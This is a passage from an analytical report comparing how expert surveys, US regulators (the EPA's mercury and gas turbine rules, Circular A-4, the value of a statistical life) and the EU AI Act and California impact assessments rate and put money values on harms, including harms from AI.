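The rest of the survey had the same problem. For each risk, experts rated the vulnerability of 14 industries and seven groups, such as users and developers, but neither list included AI systems. One expert thought only developers of general-purpose AI were vulnerable, because they would have to answer for having created a conscious being. When asked who was responsible for dealing with the risk, experts disagreed about whether it meant harm to AI systems or to people.

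Saeri and colleagues considered the AI welfare ratings too unreliable for their charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility, so they moved them to supplementary material and warned readers not to take the low scores to mean that the risk is unimportant. But they still included AI welfare in their headline finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Reporting results for 23 risks would have been more consistent. Alternatively, they could have asked two questions, one about harm to AI systems and one about harm to people who misjudge them.

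Animals had even less chance of affecting the ranking. None of the 24 risks concerns animals, and the environmental area of the scale covers endangered species and damaged ecosystems but not suffering. If automated barns let farmers keep 10 million more hens in worse conditions, an expert would have nowhere to enter the harm. The researchers acknowledge that they probably undercounted risks to animals. This omission is harder to notice than the omission of AI welfare because no expert had to give an awkward answer about animals.

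### Slow and late harms

Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture the thresholds more easily for security disasters than for gradual social change. A cyberattack that cuts off power to several countries happens on a particular day and has a measurable cost, whereas a decline in job quality has no obvious point where it goes from "substantial" to "severe".

Experts still took some gradual harms seriously, however. They gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the other three were harms that usually develop slowly: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralization (11%). Experts explained that these three problems are part of the economy and that technical safeguards won't remove them. The figure for environmental harm may be less reliable than the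 others because it comes from the smallest group of raters, 34 people who had chosen to specialise in it.

The five-year limit is a more definite exclusion. The researchers thought that three years would tie experts too closely to what AI could already do, while 10 or 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful. Five years is a reasonable choice for a government deciding what to do next, but it excludes far more of some harms than of others. The ratings can include the whole loss from a scam, because the money is gone the same day, but they cover only the damage by 2030 from a data centre's carbon dioxide, which will go on warming the planet for centuries.

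The survey period can also end after a harm's cause but before the harm itself. One expert expected people to become so dependent on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could switch them off. This expert thought the next five years might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes, even if those outcomes came later. A disaster that becomes unavoidable in 2029 but happens in 2035 adds nothing to the score. The expert who worried about mistaken decisions on AI welfare thought catastrophic mistakes were reasonably likely in the 2030s, also after the survey's cut-off.

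### Why overreliance ranks 20th

At the end of the survey, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so even the top three had only about twice the support expected by chance.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots, unsafe use in emergencies, and the loss of independence and social ties. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind easily because they are in the news, or that experts may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

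The first explanation, the news, is plausible because different people answered the two questions. Everyone could name overreliance as a top concern, but only the 111 people who claimed expertise in it could rate its severity. The study's data are public, so a researcher could check whether those 111 chose overreliance as a top concern less often than everyone else. If they chose it just as often, the news would be a poor explanation.

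The scale gives some support to the second explanation. None of its ten areas covers loneliness, lost skills or weaker judgement. One expert described overreliance as silently eroding people's ability to think critically, which becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Another, explaining a severity rating, pointed to lawyers who had filed briefs containing material invented by AI, at a cost that could easily reach $10,000 per case. That cost fits the financial column, at the bottom of the "minor" level. The erosion of judgement could affect far more people, but a rater would have to score it in a column meant for a different kind of harm.

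### What Slovic found about perceived risk

Research on how people perceive risk gives another reason why concern and severity can differ. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 review in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a group of risk experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

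The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of yearly deaths. The other groups could also estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but their sense of risk depended on other qualities of the hazard too. Slovic and his colleagues found that these qualities tended to fall into two clusters. One, "dread", includes lack of control, involuntary exposure, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other, "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to take effect. The more dread people associated with a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

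The groups were small, with only 15 experts, and the Americans were not a random sample. But the qualities they cared about are easy to recognise in AI. A severity scale that counts deaths gives the same score to 1,000 patients who knowingly accept a risky treatment and 1,000 who die because a hospital's program rejected them without their knowledge. Most people would consider the second case worse because those patients had no say.

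People can dread something mainly because it is often in the news, so a severity score that included dread could rate a harm higher just because it got more coverage. Lack of consent and unfairness, by contrast, can make a harm worse regardless of how anyone feels about it. Slovic thought public attitudes contained both wisdom and error. A study could account for both by rating consent and fairness separately from the number of people harmed.

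Saeri and colleagues did something similar. The experts rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to AI developers and governments, so people who do little to create the risks would suffer much of the damage. The researchers report this imbalance alongside the severity results, but it doesn't affect the ranking.

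Slovic's work doesn't fully explain the case of overreliance, though. People usually choose to use a chatbot, and voluntary risks tend to cause less dread. "Unknown risk" fits better, because dependence on AI is new, hard to observe and slow to do damage.

### Rankings made by other methods

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts about 33 global risks of every kind. They rated the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten.

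| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |

The adverse outcomes of AI rose further between the two lists than any other risk. Both ranks came from the same survey, so the difference shows how much the choice of period can matter. A reader who saw only the two-year list might conclude that AI was one of the least serious global risks.

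Even the two-year list doesn't imply that, because the Forum has separate categories for misinformation and cyber insecurity, which AI contributes to and which the Delphi study included among its AI risks. The Forum also doesn't tie its numbers to specific death tolls or losses. This avoids gaps like the one at $50 billion and lets respondents consider loneliness or lost skills, but nobody can tell whether two people who both choose 6 mean the same thing.

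Karanam, of University College London, reports a survey of which dangers worried AI researchers most. Malicious use led with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 3% named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. Combining malicious use and misuse would have produced a much larger leading category. The survey counted only each researcher's greatest worry, so the 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% thought human extinction impossible or mild.

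## Putting money values on harms in US regulation

The severity scale in the Delphi study treated a death as equal to $1 million at some levels and $100,000 at another, although no one chose either rate deliberately. US agencies choose these rates openly, in the regulatory impact analysis (RIA) they must prepare before issuing a major rule. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces this duty to an order President Clinton signed in 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees the analyses and writes the guidance for them.

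### From a ton of pollution to a dollar figure

Suppose a rule makes power stations emit less nitrogen oxide (NOx), a group of gases that help form ozone and fine particles in the air. Engineers first estimate how many tons of emissions the rule will prevent. Atmospheric scientists then work out how much cleaner the air will be and where. Health researchers estimate how many deaths and illnesses the cleaner air will prevent, and economists assign a dollar value to each.

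The last two steps might go like this, with invented figures. The rule lowers fine particles by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre in a region of 1 million people, where 8,000 people die each year. Studies suggest that each extra microgram per cubic metre raises the death rate by 0.6%, so the rule prevents 0.06% of the 8,000 deaths, or 4.8 a year. At $10 million per death prevented, the benefit is $48 million a year.

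An effect is included in the total only if analysts can complete every step. Analysts may know how much acid falls on a forest but have no accepted price for the damage. They may know that a pollutant harms memory but have no study that relates the dose to the size of the effect.

The benefits that agencies do value in money are mostly prevented deaths. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it forecast up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and 290,000 fewer lost workdays in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes these figures from the agency's press release. The net benefits come to about $10 million per prevented death, close to the value agencies assign to preventing a death alone, so the workdays can't have added much.

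### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If people pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, the VSL is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. Together, 100,000 people would pay $1 million for a measure that prevents one expected death among them. Nobody knows in advance whose death it will be, and the VSL is not the value of any particular person's life.

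Economists estimate the VSL from surveys and from choices such as taking a safer job or buying a safer car. US agencies now use values above $10 million, ten times the figure in this example. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin confirmed in a written answer to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the agency uses the VSL in its impact analyses and adjusts it for inflation and income growth.

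Poor people can't pay as much for safety as rich people can, so agencies apply one national average to everyone. Otherwise, a rule protecting a rich suburb would look better than one protecting the same number of people in a poor town. But a single average leaves out differences that Slovic found people care about, such as whether they chose the risk.

Analysts also discount later effects, because people generally prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. A harm worth $1 million that occurs in 30 years counts as about $552,000 today at a discount rate of 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. The rate therefore matters most for delayed harms, such as cancers that appear decades after exposure.

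### What Circular A-4 asks for

Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis, asks agencies to express effects in money where they can. If they can't, they should explain why and give the effect in its own unit, such as the number of people who fall ill. If they can't quantify it at all, they should describe it and say how important it is. The circular also tells agencies to consider a rule's important side benefits and side risks as well as its direct effects.

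When the missing effects could decide the matter, the circular recommends a threshold analysis, its name for break-even analysis. Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, have proposed a more demanding remedy.

The version of Circular A-4 in force is the one from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 with a longer text that, among other changes, lowered the main discount rate to 2%. The Trump administration then withdrew that text and restored the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) dates the withdrawal to January 2025, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates it to February. The president ordered it on January 31 and OMB carried it out the following month, which probably explains the difference.

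The circular is guidance from the White House to agencies, so companies and citizens usually can't sue to enforce it. Many laws also require the agency to decide on grounds other than the RIA, so the RIA often isn't the legal basis for a rule. Agencies still use the totals to defend their decisions in public, as the EPA did in 2024.

### Mercury from power stations

The best-known case of a narrow monetised benefit is the EPA's 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal and oil power stations. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It valued the monetised benefits of reducing mercury at $4 million to $6 million a year, so the costs were about 2,000 times as high.

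The EPA based those few million dollars only on IQ loss avoided among children whose families ate freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. Mercury from chimneys settles in lakes and rivers, builds up in fish and can harm the brains of unborn children whose mothers eat the fish. The EPA estimated that the rule would save about 0.002 IQ points for each of some 240,000 children, or roughly 500 points in total. It valued each point at around $10,000 in lost lifetime earnings, which gives about $5 million.

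This left out:

- the effects of fish from shops and the sea, which most Americans eat far more often than fish from a local lake;
- heart disease in adults;
- damage to children's memory, attention and movement that an IQ score doesn't capture;
- harm to fish-eating birds and mammals;
- cancers and other illnesses from the arsenic, nickel, chromium and acid gases that the rule also reduced.

The EPA described many of these effects in words because it lacked the data to value them, and some of the evidence, particularly on heart disease, was still in dispute. Giang and Selin (2016), in *Benefits of Mercury Controls for the United States*, later included heart disease and seafood. They estimated cumulative benefits over decades in the billions of dollars, though the figures varied enormously with the assumptions. Most of the gap between their result and $5 million a year comes from what each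 study counted.

The rule's largest monetised benefit came from reducing fine-particle pollution rather than mercury. The equipment that removes toxic pollutants also removes fine particles and the sulphur dioxide that forms them. The EPA estimated that this would prevent 4,200 to 11,000 premature deaths a year, and it put the rule's total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion. Economists call such side effects co-benefits. Even the low estimate of total benefits was nearly four times the rule's cost, but without the co-benefits the cost would have far exceeded the monetised benefits.

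### Michigan v. EPA

The Supreme Court considered the rule in 2015. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to regulate power stations' toxic emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the agency should have considered cost when it made that finding.

Justice Scalia's majority opinion compared the $9.6 billion in costs with the $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits and said it would not even be rational to impose billions in costs for "a few dollars" of benefits. That comparison made the case famous, but the ruling didn't depend on it. The Court did not find that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and it declined to decide whether the EPA could count the co-benefits. It also said the law did not require a formal analysis that assigned a monetary value to every advantage and disadvantage.

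The open question about co-benefits let successive administrations reach opposite results from much the same numbers. The Obama administration considered costs in 2016 and kept its finding. The first Trump administration set the co-benefits aside and reversed the finding in 2020, arguing that side effects should not count towards the case for a rule on toxic pollutants. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023 and tightened the limits in 2024. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the 2024 update, and health and environmental groups asked it to reconsider in the *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration*. Seventeen states, the District of Columbia, Chicago, New York City and Harris County in Texas also challenged the repeal in court, according to the State and Local Government Petitioners' *Petition for Review*.

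### How often benefits go uncounted

Mercury is one of many such cases. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, examined 45 cost-benefit analyses that the EPA prepared for major final rules between 2002 and 2015. She found that in 80% of them the agency left out whole categories of benefits for lack of data, even though it had called them important, significant or substantial.

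Sinden relied on the agency's own descriptions of the benefits, and an agency that wants to defend a rule has a reason to call its benefits important. Her 80% figure also doesn't measure how often the missing benefits would have changed the decision. If the counted benefits already exceed the costs, adding more only strengthens the case for the rule. The omission matters when the counted benefits fall short of the costs, as the benefits of reducing mercury alone did, or when the agency is choosing between a weaker and a stricter version of a rule.

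Costs are usually easier to value than benefits because companies buy filters and fuel at market prices, whereas clean lungs and healthy loons have no market price. An analysis can therefore leave out more benefits than costs, even if the people preparing it are neutral.

Business groups and some economists complain of the opposite, that agencies inflate benefits. Susan Dudley, who oversaw federal regulation under President George W. Bush, questioned the government's reported benefit totals in *OMB's Reported Benefits of Regulation* (2013) because so much of them rested on estimates of deaths from fine particles. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of the EPA's air office, told the New York Times that industry has also objected that those deaths carry too much weight in rules on other pollutants, such as mercury and lead (interview summarised by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026).

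Analysts risk double counting if they credit the mercury rule with removing particles that another rule would have removed anyway. They deal with this by comparing each rule with a baseline that already includes the others. After that, a prevented death is worth the same whichever pollutant the rule was aimed at. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, gives the example of the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit that Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel. The limit also reduced road deaths, and an analyst who ignored that reduction would have missed one of its main effects.

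Agencies can also justify a rule by citing benefits they haven't measured. In 2014 the road safety agency required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a cost of more than $500 million a year, which exceeded the monetised benefits. The agency pointed to effects it could not price, including the anguish of parents who reverse over their own child. Without an estimate of the size of these effects, the same argument would have justified a rule that cost twice as much. However, Congress had ordered the agency to act, so it had limited room to decide otherwise.

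### New limits for gas turbines

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on two benefits that it had valued for decades. It had already been leaving out benefits that it had never been able to value.

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) replaces the 2006 limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) from new gas turbines, which generate electricity at power stations, drive pipeline compressors and increasingly power data centres. In November 2024, the agency had proposed much stricter limits that would have required many turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, in which operators inject ammonia into the exhaust and a catalyst turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. The final rule bases its limits on that technology only for large turbines that run more than 45% of the time, and it relaxes the 2006 limit for large, efficient turbines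 that run less often.

The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups compared the proposal with the final rule in a petition asking the agency to reconsider. The table adds up the yearly figures in their comparison for 2027 to 2032.

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Change in NOx | 8,803 tons less | Between 765 tons less and 220 tons more |
| Change in ammonia | 774 tons more | 166 tons more |
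| Health benefits in money | $107 million to $505 million | Not estimated |

The health benefits are present values at a 2% discount rate. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* gives a higher maximum of $670 million for the proposal.

The agency still expressed the costs in dollars. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) puts the cost of the stricter limits at $19.4 million at a 3% discount rate. It estimates that the relaxed limit will save turbine owners $53.2 million to $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The net saving is $33.8 million to $87 million, but the analysis includes no figure for health to compare with it.

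### The argument from false precision

The EPA's explanation is that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It lists several sources of uncertainty, including the relation between pollution and deaths, the money value assigned to a death, and the choice of discount rate. It adds that the effects have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen.

The EPA is particularly critical of the shortcut it used when full modelling of the atmosphere wasn't practical. Analysts multiplied the tons of pollution by an average national benefit per ton. But a ton of NOx emitted upwind of a large city reaches far more people than a ton emitted in a desert, and local weather and chemistry affect how much of it turns into ozone or particles. The agency says it will keep counting emissions in tons and return to money values when it has enough confidence in the modelling, but it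 gives no date and doesn't say how much confidence would be enough.

The EPA denies that it is ignoring health. According to Newsday, a spokesperson said that "not monetizing" a health effect was not the same as "not considering or not valuing" it. Zeldin wrote on X that the agency would still consider lives saved, ABC News reported. The rule does describe the effects of ozone and fine particles in words, including asthma attacks, chronic lung disease and premature death.

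Yet the EPA doesn't say how many people will suffer these harms. Doubts about the dollar value of a death are no reason to withhold the number of deaths, which an agency following Circular A-4 would report next if it couldn't give a dollar value. By going straight from dollars to tons of emissions, the EPA left out the part of the estimate that most readers would understand best.

### The rebuttal

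Resources for the Future answered the agency point by point. The environmental economists who wrote the response work on these methods, so they have a professional stake in the dispute, but most of their claims are easy to check.

They reply that the EPA had reported uncertainty all along. Its software produces a range for each health effect as well as a central estimate. After a review by the National Academies in 2002, the EPA and OMB also asked experts how confident they were in the link between particles and deaths, and used the answers in dozens of later analyses.

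Circular A-4 and the EPA's guidelines both call for a central figure together with a range. Publishing only the central figure would mislead people, and the guidelines' remedy is to add the range. The 2024 proposal already gave a range, $107 million to $505 million.

A recent review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covered 277 studies of the value of a statistical life from 49 countries. The estimates are still inexact, but with so many studies it is hard to argue that agencies know too little about the value of preventing a death to enter a figure.

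The EPA had also suggested that it might treat benefits differently where the air already meets national standards. Resources for the Future objects that a standard is a policy decision about acceptable risk and that people still die from pollution below it. The EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies continued to find no safe threshold for long-term exposure to fine particles, though it acknowledged more uncertainty below about 8 micrograms per cubic metre. The standard is 9, so if the agency counted only the benefits of reducing pollution above the standard, it would record no benefit when a town's level fell from 9 to 8.

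Last, the EPA noted that co-benefits had made up most of the monetised benefits of many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. This objection is much stronger against the mercury rule than against the turbine rule. NOx matters largely because it forms ozone and fine particles, so reducing these is the main benefit of the turbine rule.

Resources for the Future says less about the average benefit per ton, where the EPA's criticism is more persuasive. The agency doesn't know where companies will build future turbines, so a national average could be badly wrong for any one of them. But that uncertainty is also a reason to use a wider range. Setting the benefit per ton at zero is still an estimate, and nobody at the EPA has argued that zero is the most likely value.

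The economists also complain that the agency devoted only six lines to uncertainty about costs. Its estimate of the savings depends on how many companies will build the large, efficient turbines that benefit from the relaxed limit. The EPA found one such turbine among those completed in the previous five years, and six others that ran about as much or more. It presumed that some of the owners would have chosen the efficient type under the new rule, so it assumed that two to four would be built every five years. Although this was a guess from very little evidence, the agency published the result as a range in dollars, and it could have done the same for health effects.

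### Whether the missing values change the answer

The EPA's assumptions are detailed enough to test the relaxed limit. The agency compares an efficient 370-megawatt turbine with a less efficient one that produces the same amount of electricity. Dividing its totals by the number of turbines gives the following figures for each efficient turbine.

| Effect of choosing the efficient turbine | Amount | In EPA's dollar total? |
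|---|---|---|
| Extra construction cost | $9.8 million, once | Yes |
| Gas saved | About $1.8 million a year | Yes |
| Extra NOx | About 118 tons a year | No |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | About 28,000 tonnes a year | No |

The construction cost is about $0.5 million a year when spread over 30 years at 3%, which leaves the owner with a saving of $1.3 million a year. That is roughly $11,000 for each of the 118 extra tons of NOx. If each ton does more than $11,000 of damage to health, the relaxed limit costs society more than it saves the owner.

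The agency's 2024 figures imply a value of about $14,000 to $65,000 per ton when the proposal's tons are discounted at the same 2% rate as its benefits. Even the lowest estimate is above the threshold, so counting only fuel and health, the missing value would probably have reversed the result for this part of the rule.

The avoided carbon dioxide emissions, however, favour the EPA's decision. The agency has no price for them because the government withdrew the social cost of carbon. At the earlier official price of $51 a ton, they would be worth about $1.4 million a year and would raise the threshold to about $24,000 per ton of NOx. That is within the 2024 range of health estimates, so whether the rule's benefits exceed its harms would depend on which estimate is right. By refusing to price either pollutant, the EPA left out what may be the best arguments for and against its rule.

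The equal-boundary check reveals another problem with the totals for the whole rule. The EPA counted the fuel that efficient turbines save over their full 30-year lives, but it counted the cost of running pollution controls under the stricter limits only until 2032. It acknowledged that this left out later operating costs and emission reductions, and said it had kept the proposal's period so that readers could compare the rule with the proposal.

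Counting operating costs over 30 years raises the cost of the stricter limits from $19.4 million to about $64 million. The rule's net effect then ranges from a cost of $11 million to a saving of $42 million, so a saving is no longer certain. The true result may be better, because the EPA thinks it probably overestimated costs by using the price of catalytic equipment for some turbines that could comply more cheaply. If the yearly changes forecast for 2032 continued for 30 years, NOx would fall by 450 to 8,880 tons, and the estimates would no longer include a possible increase.

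All of these totals may be too small. The EPA assumed that companies would keep building about 44 turbines a year, the average for 2020 to 2024, though it acknowledged that demand from data centres and the power sector had risen. Its 2020 inventory of 4,365 turbines included only five at computing and data-processing companies. If construction doubles, the costs, savings and pollution will all roughly double. That wouldn't change whether a particular limit is worthwhile, but it would make a mistake about the limit more expensive.

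The EPA chose between the final rule and the stricter proposal, but its analysis compares the final rule only with leaving the 2006 limits in place. The agency rejected wider use of catalytic reduction partly because some ammonia escapes and forms particles of its own. According to the Environmental Defense Fund and its co-petitioners, the final rule would produce 178 fewer tons of ammonia in 2032 than the proposal but at least 2,363 more tons of NOx. Tons alone can't show which is worse, because a ton of one may do much more damage than a ton of the other. The 2024 analysis had valued both and found that the benefits of less NOx were larger than the harm from the extra ammonia.

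### The court challenges

Six health and environmental groups sued the EPA in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 16, 2026, according to *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards* (Reilly, 2026). NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* says they object to the weaker limits and to the agency's refusal to put a money value on health. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reported the next day that the oil and gas industry has also challenged the rule.

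The petition for reconsideration, filed on the same day as the lawsuit, also objects that the public had no chance to comment on the change, because the 2024 proposal included monetised health benefits and did not indicate that the agency might abandon them. The EPA amended the rule in mid-2026, but the amendment, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), corrects technical and typographical errors in the regulatory text.

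The groups may find it easier to show that the EPA explained its decision badly than that it was legally required to use dollar values. Holmstead told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that the courts have never said exactly how (also summarised in Bracewell, 2026). Michigan v. EPA supports this reading, since the Court required the EPA to consider cost but not to put a money value on every effect.

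The change affects much more than turbines, because most of the monetised benefits of all federal regulation have for decades come from preventing deaths from ozone and fine particles. Resources for the Future studied rules that the first Trump administration wanted to repeal. Several, including a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production, looked worth repealing when the researchers counted only the savings to industry. When they also counted the lost benefits, they found that repeal would make society worse off.

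Outside researchers can still do the calculation the agency has stopped doing. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power stations would cause about $780 billion of harm through dirtier air, in addition to climate damage.

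## Official impact assessments of rules for AI

The EPA stopped valuing health benefits it had valued for decades, but officials who write rules for AI have never had an accepted price for most of the harms they want to prevent, such as biased hiring or a loss of privacy. The European Commission faced this problem when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and so did California's privacy regulator when it drafted rules on automated decisions in 2024. Both expressed the costs of their rules in money, but the Commission put no money value on any benefit, and California valued only a fall in cybercrime.

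### Five options for the AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compares five policies with leaving the law as it was:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
- separate rules for particular uses, such as face recognition in public places;
- mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only;
- the same requirements, plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems;
- mandatory requirements for all AI systems.

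The Commission chose the fourth. Its cost figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which three consultancies wrote. They estimated how many hours of work each requirement would take and multiplied the hours by average pay in the information and communication sector. The table gives their results for an average AI system, which they assumed costs €170,000 to develop.

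| Requirement | Cost per system | Does the Commission's main figure include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the data | €2,763 | Yes, reduced by about a third |
| Keeping documentation | €4,390 | Yes, reduced by about a third |
| Informing users | €3,627 | Yes, reduced by about a third |
| Making the system robust and accurate | €10,733 | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No |

The first three costs add up to about €10,800. The Commission reduced this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of the work anyway, and described the result as roughly 4–5% of the cost of a system. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports a much higher share from the same consultants. The gap comes from what each figure includes, since all five costs in the table add up to €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000.

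Leaving out robustness and accuracy is reasonable for most companies, since a developer has to make a product work whether or not the law requires it. The reason for leaving out human oversight is weaker. The Commission excluded it from the total because the organisation using the system pays for it, not the supplier. But the Commission also writes in the same document that it makes no economic difference which of them bears an obligation, because suppliers pass their costs on.

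### The total for Europe

To scale its cost estimate from one system to all of Europe, the Commission started from a high forecast of €65 billion in AI investment in 2025. If the law covered every system, compliance would cost 4–5% of that, or about €3 billion. Legislators had not yet decided which systems were high-risk, so the Commission guessed that 5% to 15% would be, which gave a total of €100 million to €500 million. Checking that systems complied would add about €100 million.

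The cost of human oversight could roughly double this total. At €170,000 each, €65 billion would pay for about 380,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. The Commission estimated that oversight would cost each user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If every high-risk system had one user who needed to add oversight, users would pay €100 million to €460 million in total each year, whereas most of the supplier's costs arise once.

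Another assumption has the opposite effect and raises the estimated cost. The Commission compared the AI Act with a Europe that had no new national laws on AI, although it expected member states to pass their own if the EU did nothing. Complying with several incompatible national laws might have cost companies as much as complying with the AI Act, or more, so the Act could have saved them money.

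### "Not quantifiable"

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the European Commission's impact assessments before publication, rejected the first draft in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) includes a table of benefits from the revised draft. The table lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as "impossible to calculate". It lists greater trust, legal certainty and use of AI as "Not directly quantifiable", meaning that they could in theory be calculated with far more data or many assumptions.

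The note's example of something impossible to calculate is the economic value of avoiding an infringement of rights. That fairly describes the value of avoiding a wrongful arrest, but the same row of the table also covers safety. The Commission wanted the law to reduce deaths, injuries and material damage from AI in products, and governments have put money values on all of these for decades. Forecasting how many injuries the law would prevent would have been difficult in 2021, when few of the products existed, but the Commission's own definitions separate a lack of data from impossibility. By combining safety with rights, the table made the whole benefit look impossible to measure.

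The Board asked the Commission for the sources of its cost estimates, an explanation of why they differed from the consultants' study, and an analysis of whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Board did not ask, in either of its opinions, for an estimate of how much harm the law would prevent or how many people it would protect.

The assessment does include one large monetary benefit, in a footnote. Researchers at the European Parliament had estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the economy and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The Commission left this figure out of its table of benefits, probably wisely, because it concerned a different and broader set of rules. Including it would have made the AI Act's benefits look hundreds of times larger than its costs, without counting any prevented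 harms.

### How the unpriced harms affected the choice

In the EPA's analysis of gas turbines, health had no effect on the dollar total. Safety and rights did affect the Commission's choice, because it scored each option in words. It judged that a voluntary label would protect people no better than the existing situation, that separate rules for particular uses would be partially better, that requirements for high-risk systems would be better, and that requirements for all AI systems would be "much more effective".

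The Commission still rejected this last option as disproportionate. Covering every system would have cost €4 billion to €6 billion including checks, against €200 million to €600 million for high-risk systems alone. The Commission wrote that the extra spending would bring little or no additional benefit, but it had not measured any of the benefits, so this claim cannot be checked.

The Commission's reasoning is plausible for a spam filter or a program that schedules factory maintenance, where failures rarely hurt anyone. But it depends on the list of high-risk uses being right. If a use that often harms people is missing from the list, the Commission's method counts the money saved by leaving it out but not the harm. The assessment also records uses that officials considered banning but decided not to ban entirely, including predictive policing and AI that allocates social security benefits.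 Environmental and societal well-being is listed among the requirements they discarded.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the part busy officials are most likely to read, gives the costs in euros and says the law would "mitigate risks" to citizens' safety and rights. The assessment covers only the original proposal. None of its five options includes separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, who must now assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

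### What California counted

California's rules have three main parts. Businesses that handle a lot of personal data must audit their cybersecurity. Businesses whose use of personal data puts privacy at significant risk must assess that risk. And businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must tell those people and often let them opt out.

*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the economic effects of the draft rules for the state. The costs in the table come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024).

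| Part of the draft rules | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards | Benefit in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308 million to $615 million | Less cybercrime |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31 million to $62 million | Less cybercrime |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125 million to $250 million | None |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | None listed | None |

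Audits and risk assessments together would save $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036, all from less cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues said they had no data to quantify the benefits of the rules on automated decisions. Those rules would cost $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion over ten years, but the monetary total includes none of their benefits.

The text describes many benefits of the rules. Companies that test hiring software might discriminate less, and people could escape prices set from their personal profiles. It also discusses the fear, depression and sense of violation that people can suffer when criminals obtain their data. In its statement of reasons for the draft rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that people have had too little control over how businesses use their information, and that biases in human judgement make people bad at assessing the risk. This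 loss of autonomy, like discrimination, is described but not quantified.

### The cybercrime estimate

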